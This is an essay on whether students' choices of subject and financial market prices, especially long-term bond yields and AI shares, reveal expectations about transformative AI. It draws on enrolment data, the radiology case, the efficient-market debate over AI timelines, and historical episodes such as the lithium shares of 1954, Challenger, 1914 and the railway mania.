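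A weak job market probably ended the latest boom in computer science enrolment. In *As the coding boom fades, computer science grads focus on AI skills* (2026), Hollingsworth and Forster put unemployment among recent graduates in computer science and computer engineering at about 7.1%, and report that advertisements for software developers on the job site Indeed peaked in early 2022. Students respond to the chance of finding work, so poor hiring could reduce enrolment even if none of them had thought about the future of AI. AI may be one cause of the poor hiring, but students would then be reacting to its existing effect on entry-level jobs, which is weak evidence of how far they expect it to advance.

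Goldman Sachs attributes the fall in computer science enrolment to AI. Its analysis, which Lichtenberg (2026) describes in *College students are voting with their feet on AI*, ranked more than 180 subjects by the risk that AI will displace workers in the jobs their graduates take. In 2025–26, enrolment moved away from the riskier subjects for the first time. The Goldman economist Pierfrancesco Mei said such shifts usually take a few years, but this one may be quicker because AI gets so much attention. However, computer science enrolment first fell in 2025, about three years after job advertisements for developers peaked, which is a normal delay by Mei's standard.

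The Economic Innovation Group's *How Students and Recent Grads are Responding to the Rise of AI* used Clearinghouse data and reached the opposite conclusion. Enrolment in the degrees most exposed to AI was 8% higher in 2025 than in 2017, because growth in engineering and other exposed subjects outweighed the fall in computer science. Much of the disagreement is over engineering, which the group counts as highly exposed and Lichtenberg describes as less so. The two analyses are closer on recent changes, since more exposed degrees also grew more slowly in the group's data between 2024 and 2025, though the relationship narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

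Students are also moving within computing, choosing applied and data-focused courses over traditional computer science, according to the National Student Clearinghouse. The US government classifies data science under interdisciplinary studies, so a student who switches to it is no longer counted in the computer science total, despite preparing for much the same work.

### Whether beliefs about AI change what people study

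In October 2025 Gallup surveyed 3,801 American students for the Lumina Foundation. According to *College Students Weigh AI's Impact on Majors and Careers*, 42% of those taking bachelor's degrees had given at least a fair amount of thought to changing subject because of AI, and 13% said they had changed. Gallup didn't report which way they moved, so a student who left history for data science to learn about AI would count the same as one who left programming for nursing. The respondents also came from an opt-in online panel, and people are not always good at explaining their own choices.

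Most Swiss teenagers choose one of about 240 apprenticeships at around 15, and many look for places on a national website. *This Time It's Different* (Goller, Gschwendt and Wolter, 2023) compared searches on the site before and after the launch of ChatGPT, adjusting for the season, holidays and the popularity of each occupation. Searches fell by about 8% overall, by 5% for manual occupations, by 14% for mainly cognitive ones and by 18% for those involving routine cognitive work.

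ChatGPT could not do manual work, so the 5% fall for manual occupations may reflect general uncertainty or something else that changed at the time. All the teenagers were exposed to the news, so the nine-point gap between cognitive and manual occupations is better evidence than the average change. Searches did not fall in the weeks before the launch, so teenagers were reacting to public news about AI rather than anticipating it. Their choices therefore give a forecaster little information beyond the news itself.

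They may also have been avoiding AI itself more than unemployment. Gschwendt, Viarengo and Zöllner (2026), in *Generative AI and Career Choices*, asked more than 7,000 Swiss adolescents to choose between pairs of imaginary training programmes. The programmes differed in salary, access to further training, the share of daily tasks done with generative AI, and the risk that technology would replace the whole occupation within five years. Adolescents generally disliked working with AI, girls more than boys, but they welcomed more of it as long as their use stayed moderate and the risk of replacement did not rise. A teenager may therefore avoid an AI-heavy occupation because they don't want to work with AI, even if they expect the occupation to survive.

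Unlike some other surveys, *Excited, Skeptical, or Worried?* (2025) found that generative AI had minimal influence on whether high-school students chose to study computing. Two registered experiments should give firmer answers, because they tell some students about AI's effects on particular careers and may then follow their actual choices in official records. *Adapting to AI* is set at a large American state university. *The Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Career Choice* (Cullen and colleagues, 2026) gives people either a hopeful or a gloomy account of AI and measures the effect on their plans.

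### Radiology after 2016

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would be better than them at reading scans within five years, or perhaps ten. In a Canadian survey of medical students that Gong and colleagues published in 2019, about one in six of those who would otherwise have made radiology their first choice had ruled it out because of anxiety about AI.

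Applications to radiology programmes had slumped earlier in the 2010s, when new radiologists had trouble finding jobs, but they recovered after Hinton's warning as the jobs came back. Deena Mousa reported in the magazine *Works in Progress* in 2025 that American programmes had offered a record 1,208 training posts that year, 4% more than in 2024. Radiologists earned an average of $520,000, 48% more than in 2015, or around 9% more after inflation. Pay and entry rose together, which suggests growing demand for radiologists rather than an obsolescence premium.

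Hinton was largely right that the software would improve. In 2017 a Stanford team released CheXNet, which detected pneumonia on a set of chest X-rays better than the average of four radiologists. By 2025 American regulators had cleared more than 700 AI products for radiology. Mousa gives several reasons why these products had not replaced radiologists. Models often did worse on scans from hospitals that had not supplied their training data, and regulators and insurers were slow to accept software working alone. Radiologists also spent only 36% of their time reading images in one study of three hospitals. Hinton told *The New York Times* in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly in 2016, had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about timing but not direction.

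A student who gave up radiology in 2016 because of AI would otherwise have finished training in the early 2020s, when employers were struggling to fill posts. The student would have been right that the technology would improve but wrong about its effect on jobs. Applications to radiology were also poor evidence about AI capability, because they held steady while the software improved rapidly. Radiology students had only a forecast to go on, but computer science students today can see older friends failing to find work.

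### How old the beliefs are

The choices behind each published figure were made at different times.

| Figure | When students made the choice |
|---|---|
| Searches for apprenticeships | The same day |
| Introductory courses and newly declared majors in 2026 | Mostly in the past year |
| Total enrolment in autumn 2026 | 2022 to 2026 |
| Degrees awarded in 2026 | Mostly 2022 to 2024 |

Stanford awarded almost 14% fewer computer science degrees in 2026 than in 2025 (Bensen, *Fewer computer science students graduate from Stanford. What comes next?*, 2026). Most of those graduates started a few weeks before ChatGPT's release and chose a subject over the next two years, so the drop reflects the mood of 2023 and 2024 more than that of 2026. The workforce adjusts even more slowly, and Shimotsu and Majumdar estimated in *Enrollment Responses To Labour Market Conditions* (2006) that the Canadian market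 for scientists and engineers takes two to eight years, on top of four years of study, to make most of its adjustment to a lasting change in research spending.

Students' choices between subjects mostly show which entry-level jobs they think are at risk, and current hiring strongly influences that judgement. A fall in enrolment in a subject whose graduates still found work easily would be better evidence that students expected automation. Total enrolment bears more directly on transformative AI, because someone who expected AI to do nearly all work within five years would have little financial reason to spend four of them on a degree. American undergraduate numbers are still rising slightly, so few young people seem to be acting on that expectation. However, scarce jobs also encourage enrolment, because students give up less in wages by studying, and 14% of the bachelor's students in Gallup's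 survey said that preparing for AI and other new technology was an important reason they had enrolled.

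## Judging whether investors could correct a wrong price

Economists trust market prices largely because someone who knows better might profit by betting against investors who are wrong. Nobody can profit this way when thousands of eighteen-year-olds misjudge a career. If bond investors misjudge AI, a better-informed person could profit only if they were able to place a bet, keep it open long enough and enjoy the winnings.

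### The case for trusting prices

If a bond sells for $80 when public information shows that it is worth $90, people who notice will buy it and bid the price up until it is close to $90. According to the efficient market hypothesis, prices therefore already reflect public information, and nobody can expect to beat other investors by using it. Chow and colleagues treat this as an ordinary no-free-lunch rule, not a claim that prices turn out to be right. An efficient price is the best available guess. It will almost certainly prove too high or too low, but nobody can tell in advance which. Most investors don't need to be well informed for this to work, because a few people with enough money and confidence can move a price.

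Chow and colleagues estimated how much traders could make by betting against a mistake about AI in bond prices. Private investors held about $17 trillion of Treasuries, whose prices fall by about 4% for each percentage point that yields rise. A three-point rise would therefore cost bondholders 12%, or $2 trillion. Bonds with more than ten years to run account for just over half of that loss, so Chow and colleagues put the potential profit at $1 trillion and doubted that professional traders would ignore it. But no trader could collect everything bondholders lost, because betting against a large part of the market would itself push yields up and leave a much smaller profit.

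### Limits that apply to any market

Economists need a model of the right price to call a price wrong, so any test of market efficiency is also a test of the model. Eugene Fama pointed out this joint-hypothesis problem in 1970. If real yields look too low for an economy about to grow very fast, investors may be mistaken, or the savings formula may be wrong, as Maresca's 2026 model suggests. Trading profits don't settle whether a price was wrong either. Someone who bet against thirty-year TIPS at the end of 2022, when they yielded 1.6%, has probably made money, but if Halperin is right, mainly because of monetary policy.

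Information also costs money. Grossman and Stiglitz, in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980), argued that if prices revealed everything, nobody would pay to find anything out, and then prices would have nothing to reveal. Prices must stay wrong by enough to reward the people who do the research. In their worked example, the share of the informed traders' knowledge that the price fails to reveal is

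(*e*^(2*ac*) − 1) / *n*

where *c* is the cost of the information and *a* measures how much traders dislike risk. The ratio *n* compares the variation in the asset's return that the information predicts with the variation that it doesn't. If *ac* is 0.05 and the information predicts half of the variation (*n* = 1), the price hides 11% of what informed traders know. If it predicts a sixth (*n* = 0.2), the price hides 53%. If it predicts a eleventh (*n* = 0.1), the formula gives more than 1, which means that nobody buys the information and the price contains none of it.

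Inflation reports and Federal Reserve decisions determine most of a long bond's return over the next year. A trader who has to show results within a year can therefore predict very little of that return from even an excellent forecast of AI in the 2040s, so the forecast may not be worth the cost of producing.

Traders can also run out of money before they are proved right. *The Limits of Arbitrage* (Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) gives the example of two nearly identical contracts on German government bonds, one selling for 240,000 marks in London and the other for 245,000 in Frankfurt. A trader buys the first and sells the second, putting down deposits totalling 6,500 marks. If the Frankfurt price rises to 250,000 before the two converge, the trader must find another 5,000 marks at once. The opportunity is now twice as good, but a trader without the cash has to close the position at a loss.

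Most such traders manage other people's money, and clients who don't understand the strategy see only the loss. If clients withdraw $2 for every $1 a fund loses, a $100 million fund that loses $10 million will shrink to $70 million, just when it has most to gain from investing more. Its managers know this, so they will bet cautiously from the start.

### Trades open to someone who expects AI soon

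| Trade | How it pays | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Borrow for decades at a fixed rate, for instance with a mortgage | The borrower spends now and repays when money matters less, or never | Lenders want collateral, and the debt remains if AI is slow to arrive |
| Sell long bonds short, meaning borrow them, sell them and buy them back later | Yields rise, so the bonds become cheaper to buy back | Yields may fall first |
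| Buy AI shares | Other investors come to expect higher AI profits | Competition, taxes or higher interest rates may reduce the shares' value |
| Buy options, which give the right to buy AI shares at a fixed price until a set date | The shares rise well above that price in time | If the rise comes too late, the buyer loses everything paid for the option |

Chow and colleagues recommended the second trade to anyone who believed in short timelines. Suppose a trader sells short a thirty-year inflation-linked bond for $100 when its real yield is 2.7%. The trader pays $2.70 a year in interest on the bond. If the $100 earns 1.7% after inflation, the trader receives $1.70 a year, so the position costs $1 a year to hold. The table shows the result after three years, when the bond has 27 years left. All amounts are after inflation.

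| Real yield after three years | Price of the bond | Trader's gain or loss after holding costs |
|---|---|---|
| 4.7% | $69.80 | +$27 |
| 3.7% | $83.10 | +$14 |
| 2.7% | $100.00 | −$3 |
| 1.7% | $121.50 | −$25 |

Chow and colleagues used a shortcut, multiplying the change in yield by the bond's duration, a measure of how sensitive its price is to yields. This bond's duration is about 20, so the shortcut predicts a 40% fall in price from a two-point rise in yield. The actual fall is 30%, because the bond has three years less to run and because each further rise in yield lowers the price by less. Their shortcut estimate that a three-point rise would cut the value of a fund of long TIPS by 60% is also too high, though they noted that a full calculation would have to allow for this.

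The trade needs a fairly high chance of success to be worth making. A trader who sees a 20% chance that the yield will fall to 1.7%, and otherwise expects it to rise to 4.7% or stay put, needs the chance of a rise to be at least 24% to break even. This is the chance that yields will rise within three years, not the chance of transformative AI. A trader could be certain that AI will transform the economy in 2034 and still lose money if other investors aren't convinced by 2029.

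### Who could hold the bet

Professional traders usually deposit only part of the value of what they sell. Suppose the trader deposits $20 for each $100 bond and the yield falls to 1.7% within the first year. The bond now costs about $123, so the $23 loss exceeds the deposit, and the broker closes the position unless the trader adds cash. Once the position is closed, the trader gains nothing if the yield later rises to 4.7%. Yields that move six basis points on a typical day move nearly a full percentage point in a typical year, so a trader with a perfect AI forecast could easily be forced out this way.

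Putting down the full $100 avoids this danger, but the gain is then only 27% over three years, or about 8% a year, even if the forecast is right. The seven companies that Furman studied more than tripled in value in four years, which helps explain why people who expect rapid AI progress have mostly bought shares.

Professional investors face limits on how long they can wait for a trade to pay off. In the comments on *AGI and the EMH*, the January 2023 post by Chow and colleagues, someone who traded interest rates for a large hedge fund wrote that bond traders don't price in events more than one or two years ahead, even events they know are coming. Over ten years, a war or a pandemic could ruin the trade even if the AI forecast were accurate. Another commenter wrote that nobody at the trading firm Jane Street bets the firm's money on interest rates for several years. Anyone who wanted to would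 have to leave and persuade someone else to provide hundreds of millions of dollars.

The hedge-fund trader also argued that the Federal Reserve would fight a speculative rise in rates, because higher rates would discourage borrowing and damage the economy long before any AI boom arrived. The Fed could cut short-term rates and buy bonds until traders betting on higher rates gave up. This is a good reason to fear losing money over three years, but a weaker reason to expect low yields for thirty, because holding rates down while people spent in anticipation of a boom would eventually cause inflation. The Fed also did not prevent long-term yields from rising in 2026.

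Pension funds can wait for decades, but their job is to pay pensions in the 2040s. A manager who sold all the long bonds because humanity might not survive until then would struggle to defend the decision if it did. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, described the same problem for a bond trader. A trader who bets on extinction will die with everyone else if the bet is right, and will probably be embarrassed and fired if it is wrong.

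### What the winnings would be worth

Chow and colleagues argued that anyone with short timelines was either wrong or missing a chance to profit. An April 2023 reply, *No, the EMH does not imply that markets have long AGI timelines*, described a hypothetical machine that pays $100 one day after transformative AI arrives. The post assumes money will be worthless by then because everyone will be either dead or extremely rich, so the machine's last owner should pay nothing for it. Earlier buyers would know this and should also pay nothing, unless they hoped to sell it to someone more foolish. On this argument, the machine is worthless today, however soon AI arrives.

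A bet against bonds can make money before AI arrives, but the reply argued that this requires something like tens of millions of people to start saving less. The world has more than $500 trillion of assets, so even the richest investors can't spend enough to move interest rates. The reply therefore compared interest rates to a poll of the upper middle class in America and Europe.

This goes too far, because traders can push yields up as soon as they expect others to save less. The machine argument also depends on money losing its value overnight. If AI instead sped up growth, people would take years to get rich, and the machine's $100 would still be worth nearly $100 the day after the boom began. People who saw a gradual boom coming could therefore profit from it, so low yields are evidence that few wealthy investors expect one soon.

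Investors cannot insure against sudden extinction as they can against a house fire, because nobody would be left to pay a claim or receive it. A bet against bonds could pay out only if enough other investors became frightened while the winner still had time to spend the money. One commenter on *AGI and the EMH* described the prize as eight-figure wealth and three years of normal life left, and doubted that it would attract many traders.

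Borrowing avoids part of this problem because the borrower gets the money up front. Chow and colleagues gave the extreme example of someone who sees a 50% chance that humanity will be extinct next year. That person can borrow $10 at zero interest and expect to repay only $5, so borrowing looks attractive at any rate below 100%. They suggested that philanthropists with short timelines borrow to pay for AI safety work. Yudkowsky answered that this would make sense only if timelines were much shorter, long-term loans were available, and there was something useful to do with the money.

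The private benefit of spending early can also be small. Suppose someone with *γ* at 1 has $2 million to last 40 years and earns no interest, so they plan to spend $50,000 a year. They then learn that there is a 50% chance everyone will die in five years. Their best plan is now to spend $89,000 a year until then and $44,000 a year afterwards if they survive. Switching to this plan benefits them only as much as a 3.7% rise in spending for life. Many people wouldn't bother to rearrange their finances for that, even if they fully believed the forecast.

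### The replies to the critics

Chow and colleagues replied that the critics' objection would rule out ever betting that a price will be corrected, because any such bet pays only when other investors eventually agree. Their reply works for a boom, since rising output and profits would force sceptics to change their minds, but not for sudden extinction, since no event would prove the believer right while anyone was left to pay.

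Other commenters doubted that traders had considered the question at all. One argued that prices can only combine the views traders hold, and that traders had not assigned any probability to transformative AI. Chow and colleagues replied that the fund manager Cathie Wood expected AGI within 6 to 12 years and had invested accordingly, and that Masayoshi Son had raised $100 billion for SoftBank's Vision Fund on the idea that superintelligence would arrive by 2047. But both invested in technology companies, and the hedge-fund trader said that nobody in the government bond market was discussing a large rise in growth from AI. That was in 2023, and the objection is weaker now that bank strategists discuss AI as a cause of rising yields.

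A reply to the April post argued that short timelines did offer ways to make money. It said that people who foresaw AI's progress had already made a lot from Nvidia, DeepMind and OpenAI, and preferred shares to bets on interest rates because the returns were better. They also liked cheap thirty-year mortgages. Many thought that property rights might survive AGI, so their winnings would still be useful. They were too few to set the price of chip companies, let alone of government bonds.

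*Against using stock prices to forecast AI timelines*, a companion to the January post by Chow and colleagues, argued that bonds were better evidence than shares because AI could lower share prices by raising interest rates. But shares can be a profitable investment even if their prices are a noisy guide to timelines, and the large gains on AI shares since 2022 gave people who expected rapid progress more money to trade with. Similar gains on bond bets would have increased their influence on yields, but few of them seem to have made such bets.

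Low rates are evidence that most investors don't expect AGI soon, but one can't work out investors' exact beliefs about AGI from rates alone. A commenter on *AGI cannot be predicted from real interest rates*, a separate critique, accepts this limit because extra money might keep its value. This is the most defensible conclusion from the exchange, and it is narrower than either side's first position.

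### San Francisco and the bond market

Halperin contrasts the tens of billions of dollars that people in San Francisco are moving with the calm of the bond market. This seems to favour the bond market, which is far larger. Its size gives more people a reason to look for mistakes, but it also makes those mistakes harder for a minority to correct. If believers sold $50 billion of Treasuries short, that would be 0.3% of the $17 trillion that private investors held in 2023. The same sum spent on shares in one AI developer could change its valuation considerably.

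People who are confident about AI also have little reason to bet against bonds. If they expect an AI company to double in value, they would rather invest in it than use the money as a deposit on a bond trade. Bond prices can therefore stay steady even if the best-informed people in San Francisco are right about AI.

Their spending does affect bond yields through the borrowing that pays for data centres. Halperin told the Mercatus Center that Meta alone had recently sold about $27 billion of bonds. A rise in yields caused by this borrowing would not necessarily mean that bond investors had accepted the AI forecasts common in San Francisco.

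The two groups may not disagree, as Wachter and Wachter's model also suggests. Halperin thinks AI companies could keep growing very quickly, in a boom like that of the late 1990s, without bringing 30% growth to the whole economy in the next five years.

### A checklist for trusting a price

The same market can deserve trust on one question and not on another, so a forecaster should apply the checks to a specific belief.

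| Check | AI shares, on profits in the next few years | Long bonds, on a gradual boom | Long bonds, on sudden extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do the people who trade the asset think about the question? | Yes, constantly | More than in 2023 | Rarely |
| Is there a trade that pays if the price is wrong? | Yes, buying the shares or selling them short | Yes, selling bonds short | Mainly borrowing, if someone will lend |
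| Would other investors see the mistake within about three years? | Often, because companies report profits every quarter | Only if growth picks up by then | Probably not in time |
| Would the winner still value the money? | Yes | Yes, because people take years to get rich | No |
| Would the belief move the price more than other news does? | Sometimes | Only if investors expect very fast growth with some confidence | Only if many investors see a yearly risk of at least a percentage point or two |
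| Have people who were right before gained more money to trade with? | Yes | Little sign of it | No, because nobody can collect |

Bond yields score poorly in the last column. They show that few investors act as if extinction were near, but they would look much the same if a well-informed minority had good reason to expect it, so they are weak evidence that the minority is wrong. They are much better evidence against a gradual boom only a few years away, since a trader who saw one coming could profit from it and would live to spend the money.

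## Checking when markets foresaw change and when they did not

Investors' record can show which of these checks matter most in cases where historians know an asset's price on a given date, have some idea of what people could have known then, and know what happened next. The two best-known successes both involve engineering secrets and the shares of a single supplier.

### A bomb and a booster rocket

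In the early 1950s Armen Alchian, an economist at the research institute RAND, wanted to know which metal the United States was using as fuel in its new hydrogen bombs. RAND's physicists couldn't tell him, so he looked up which companies made the likely metals and followed their share prices. Shares in the Lithium Corporation of America were rising much faster than the rest, and lithium was in fact the metal being used. Alchian circulated a memo called "The Stock Market Speaks", and the head of RAND told him to suppress it.

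No copy of the memo survives, so Newhard (*The stock market speaks*, 2014) rebuilt the test from old newspaper price lists. The shares fell to $3.50 in mid-September 1953 and ended the year at $5.13. They reached $8.88 on 26 February 1954, the last trading day before the first American test of a lithium-fuelled bomb. By 23 March they cost $13.13, although newspapers had not yet named lithium as the fuel. Over 1954 they rose 461%, while shares in the producers of three rival metals rose 61 to 64%.

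Alchian remembered the shares rising from $2 or $3 in August to about $13 in December. They didn't reach $13 until after the test, so either he wrote the memo later than he recalled or he saw a much smaller rise. *Explosive returns* (Struby, 2024) found that the smaller rise of late 1953 was statistically significant from mid-November to mid-December when compared with January to July of that year. Ending the comparison period a month earlier weakened the result, and when data from later in 1954 were added, the rise was not significant until the end of March.

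Investors may also have been buying a fast-growing business without thinking about bombs, since on 30 November the company reported revenue per share eight times higher than a year before. If government orders caused some of that growth, the secret could have reached the share price through the company's accounts. Lithium was not a complete secret either, since *Popular Science* had suggested it as a bomb ingredient in 1952. With four candidate metals, a random guess would have been right a quarter of the time.

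The other success came within minutes of the space shuttle *Challenger* exploding at 11:39 on 28 January 1986. Maloney and Mulherin (2003), in *The complexity of price discovery in an efficient market*, followed the shares of the shuttle's four main contractors. So many people tried to sell shares in one, Morton Thiokol, that the New York Stock Exchange halted trading in them 13 minutes after the explosion. They ended the day down 11.9%, while shares in the other three fell by 2 to 3%. Morton Thiokol had made the booster rockets. Two weeks after the explosion, the physicist Richard Feynman showed that the rockets' seals stiffened in the cold, and in June a presidential commission named the seals as the cause.

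Even the size of the fall was about right. The company lost $200 million in value, and Maloney and Mulherin put the later cost of the disaster at roughly $207 million: $17 million in settlements and penalties, $40 million of profit lost on repairs and $150 million of profit lost on a contract the company didn't bid for.

Crooked Timber's *Crowds and market caps* (2005) discusses the objection that Morton Thiokol's shares fell more than other contractors' simply because it depended more on the shuttle. NASA provided 18% of its sales, compared with 9 to 12% for the other contractors, but Maloney and Mulherin calculate that this would explain a fall of only about 4.5%.

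The researchers could not find out how the information reached the price. Some of the company's engineers had advised against launching that morning, but the records show no sales by senior insiders that day, and junior staff did not have to report their sales. Traders may have guessed, again with a one in four chance of being right. The engineers had worried about the seals for at least a year, but this did not show in the price before the launch, and the day before it analysts at one brokerage were still warmly recommending the company. Investors interpreted the event quickly once it was public, but that is a different skill from foreseeing it.

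### July 1914 and February 2020

The heir to the Austrian throne was shot dead on 28 June 1914. Ferguson (2008), in *Earning from History?*, gives the weekly yields on European government bonds that summer.

| Bonds | 26 June | 24 July | 31 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| British | 3.33% | 3.33% | 3.55% |
| German | 3.90% | 3.95% | 4.11% |
| Austrian | 4.71% | 5.00% | 5.13% |

Only Austrian bond yields moved much before the last week of July 1914. By 31 July, the London and New York stock exchanges had both closed. British bonds lost about 9% of their price by the end of the year, and Austrian bonds lost 23%. Anyone who kept British government bonds until 1920 lost 46% after inflation.

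Investors knew that war was possible. Ferguson (2005), in *Political Risk and the International Bond Market*, quotes *The Economist* on the damage that a great European war would obviously do to financial markets. But investors had also lived through a decade of crises over Morocco and the Balkans without such a war. Ferguson concludes that the war was not very probable beforehand, and if so, bond prices may not have been wrong. If investors in early July saw a 5% chance of a war that would cut the price of British bonds by 9%, they would have paid about half a percent less for them, raising the yield by less than two basis points. Yields that summer moved by up to five basis points in an ordinary week, so a change that small would have been hard to detect. A 50% chance would have added about 16 basis points, so the calm of July does show that investors thought war unlikely, but not whether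 they put the chance at 1% or 10%.

The 1930s make a good comparison because investors in London again faced the danger of a world war, this time with a recent example in mind. Ferguson found that German bonds began to fall in London almost as soon as Hitler took power in January 1933, and French bonds from 1935. The Depression and a wave of defaults were also pushing foreign bonds down, so fear of war doesn't explain the whole fall. Ferguson suggests that a world war stops affecting investors' behaviour after about 25 years. Investors can also draw the wrong lessons from a war, since American shares did better than British shares in the First World War and worse in the Second.

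The recent epidemics that investors could look to in early 2020 were misleading examples. *Structural Breaks in Interactive Effects Panels and the Stock Market Reaction* (2021) notes that news coverage that January resembled the early coverage of SARS and Ebola. China confirmed on 20 January that the new coronavirus was spreading between people, and closed off the city of Wuhan three days later. *US Equity Risk Premiums during the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2020) estimates that the risk premium on American shares was then still in its usual range of 3 to 6%. The premium was still normal on 14 February, the day of Europe's first death. *Inside the Mind of Investors During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Fallahgoul, 2020) dates the market's record high to 19 February, four weeks after Wuhan closed. Within five weeks of that high, American shares had lost about a third of their value.

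Differences between companies appeared much sooner. Ramelli and Wagner (2020) found that American firms with business in China returned 7.1% less than comparable firms between 2 January and 6 March. For firms with Chinese suppliers, about half of the effect up to 21 February appeared in the first part of January, when no company had yet mentioned the virus on an international call with investors and a trade deal between the two countries should have helped such firms. Over several weeks, many other things could have contributed to these differences. Still, some investors probably saw trouble coming, and a forecaster who watched only the share index would have missed this early sign.

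### Nvidia before ChatGPT

In mid-October 2022, about six weeks before ChatGPT appeared, the stock market valued Nvidia at about $280 billion. At the rate of its latest quarter, Nvidia would now make almost that much profit in a year. Its quarterly revenue from data centres, then $3.8 billion, has since grown 28-fold.

Hindsight exaggerates the market's failure to foresee Nvidia's rise, which looks like the worst failure of all. An investor who required a 15% annual return and knew in autumn 2022 that Nvidia would be worth $3.3 trillion in December 2026 would have paid about $1.85 trillion for it. If Nvidia would otherwise have been worth $200 billion, its actual price is consistent with a 5% chance of the boom. Anyone who calls that price a mistake has to argue that 5% was too low given what people could know at the time.

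Some people did have reason to think so, because OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and the few who had used it knew more about the technology than almost any shareholder. But unlike the people who knew about the lithium purchase, they knew only what the technology could do. They still had to guess whether customers would pay for it, how soon, and whose chips would run it. Even after the public had used ChatGPT for six months, Nvidia's sales forecast of May 2023 was about 50% above what analysts expected, and its shares rose 24% in a day.

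### Right about the technology, wrong about the profits

British investors in the 1840s expected railways to change the country, and the railways did. But an index of railway shares fell by 64% between the summer of 1845 and the end of 1849. Odlyzko (2010), in *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets*, argues that reliable figures available at the time showed there would not be enough demand. In 1844 an average mile of line had cost about £35,700 to build and brought in £3,280 a year. If running the trains took 40% of that revenue, the owners earned 5.5% a year on the cost of building the line. Later lines would serve quieter places and probably earn less.

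Campbell (2012), in *Myopic Rationality in a Mania*, judges the shareholders less harshly, finding that they priced short-term changes in dividends correctly but could not predict later ones. Their most recent experience, the first railway boom of the 1830s, may also have misled them. It was just as speculative, and Odlyzko (2010), in *This time is different*, shows that it was profitable for investors.

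Internet shares followed a similar path. The Nasdaq index quadrupled between 1996 and March 2000, then fell back to its 1996 level by October 2002. *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices* (Pástor and Veronesi, 2009) explains how this can happen even when everyone is rational. *This is How the AI Stock Boom Plays Out* (Advisor Perspectives, 2025) reports that an MIT conference in October 2025 was devoted to the paper.

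In their model nobody knows at first how much a new technology will raise productivity. A few firms try it on a small scale, and everyone learns from the results. The rest of the economy switches only if the expected yearly gain is at least

−ln(1 − *κ*)/*A* + ½(*γ* − 1)*Aσ*²

where *κ* is the share of existing capital that switching uses up, *σ* is the remaining uncertainty about the gain, *γ* is people's dislike of risk, and *A* grows with the time left to benefit. If *κ* is 10%, *γ* is 4, *A* is 10 and *σ* is 2%, the economy switches only for an expected gain of at least 1.65 percentage points a year.

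Uncertainty about growth raises the share prices of firms that try a new technology. Suppose a share will pay a $5 dividend next year and investors require a return of 8%. If they are sure the dividend will grow 3% a year, the share is worth $100. If growth is equally likely to be 1% or 5%, the share is worth either $71 or $167, an average of $119. Once good results convince investors that growth will be 5%, the price rises to $167.

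The price falls in the third step. While only a few firms use the technology, its failure would barely affect most people's wealth. Once the whole economy is about to depend on it, a disappointment would reduce everyone's income and the value of their shares at the same time, so investors want a higher return for the risk. If they now require 12%, the share is worth $71, even though they still expect 5% growth.

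Investors in the model never expect this fall. Across 50,000 simulations, they earned on average what they expected. The rise and fall appears only in hindsight, in the cases where the economy adopted the technology, because both the good news and the extra risk arrived in those cases.

The model also implies that shares in new and old industries should move together more closely as adoption nears, and that both should become more volatile. In 1997 the Nasdaq typically moved by about 1% when older shares moved by 1%. By 2002 it moved by about 2%, and volatility had risen sharply in both groups. American railway shares behaved similarly before 1857. An ordinary panic could produce much the same pattern, and the model does not account for Odlyzko's evidence that investors ignored public figures. But the model suggests that a fall in AI shares does not always mean investors have lost faith in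 AI. If the shares of banks and retailers became more volatile at the same time, investors might be growing more confident that the whole economy will adopt it.

Government bonds are a separate test for those years. In a speech that Pástor and Veronesi quote, Ben Bernanke said that American output per hour grew by about 1.5% a year from the early 1970s to 1995, 2.5% from 1995 to 2000 and 3.5% from the end of 2000 to the end of 2003. The first ten-year TIPS, sold in January 1997, paid 3⅜% after inflation, and those sold in January 2000 paid 4¼%. That rise of nearly one percentage point is about what the savings formula predicts for one extra percentage point of growth if *γ* is 1.

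US productivity growth sped up before inflation-protected Treasury bonds (TIPS) existed, so their yields can't show whether bond investors saw it coming. Real yields rose during the first part of the boom, but the Federal Reserve was also raising short-term rates in 1999 and early 2000. Yields then fell during the second part, even though productivity was growing faster than in the late 1990s. The ten-year TIPS sold in July 2003, after a recession and deep rate cuts, paid only 1⅞%.

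### What separates the cases

| Case | Who knew the important facts | When the truth would show | Precedent | Did the asset depend directly on the outcome? | When the price moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lithium Corporation, 1953–54 | Weapons scientists, officials, perhaps the company | Within months | Earlier bomb programmes | Yes | Probably months before the test |
| Morton Thiokol, 1986 | Engineers at the company and NASA | Within months | None | Partly | Minutes after the explosion |
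| British bonds, 1914 | A few ministers and generals | Within weeks | None for a century | Partly | In the last week |
| German bonds in London, 1930s | Anyone who read a newspaper | Within years | 1914 | Yes | Years before the war |
| American share index, 2020 | Epidemiologists, then the public | Within weeks | SARS and Ebola, which misled | Partly | Four weeks after Wuhan closed |
| Nvidia, 2022 | People at AI companies, in part | Within months or years | None for demand on this scale | Yes | After ChatGPT |
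| Railway shares, 1845 | Anyone who checked the traffic figures | Within years | The 1830s boom, which misled | Yes | Up too far, then down |
| Internet shares, 1999 | Nobody | Within years | Earlier technology booms | Yes | Up too far, then down |
| Ten-year TIPS, 1997–2000 | Nobody | Within years | Earlier periods of fast growth | Only through growth | During the boom |

No single feature explains when markets foresaw change. A direct link between asset and outcome helped with lithium, but it was not enough with railway, internet and Nvidia shares. Knowing that the outcome would come soon did not help in 1914 or 2020. The prices of Lithium Corporation and German bonds moved earliest. Both had a direct link to the outcome, and investors also knew of actual orders in the first case and had a vivid memory to draw on in the second. Nine cases are too few to show how much each feature matters.

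Sales of AI chips over the next year resemble the lithium case. Suppliers and customers know what has been ordered, quarterly reports soon reveal it, and chipmakers' share prices depend directly on sales. Investors should therefore be fairly good at anticipating those sales, but much worse at judging profits in the 2030s, as the railway shareholders were. For long-term bond yields, transformative AI looks more like 1914. A few researchers have the best information, and even they disagree about what it means. Nothing comparable has happened before, and transformative AI would affect Treasury yields only through growth, saving and the government's finances.

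Bond investors today have one advantage over those of 1914, because anyone can use a new AI model, whereas few people could read the diplomatic telegrams. An AI boom would also take years to develop, so yields would probably rise while it was under way, as they did in the late 1990s. But the historical cases give little reason to expect yields to rise years in advance. Steady yields are therefore only weak evidence against short timelines, and a forecaster who relies on the bond market for warning may get it late.

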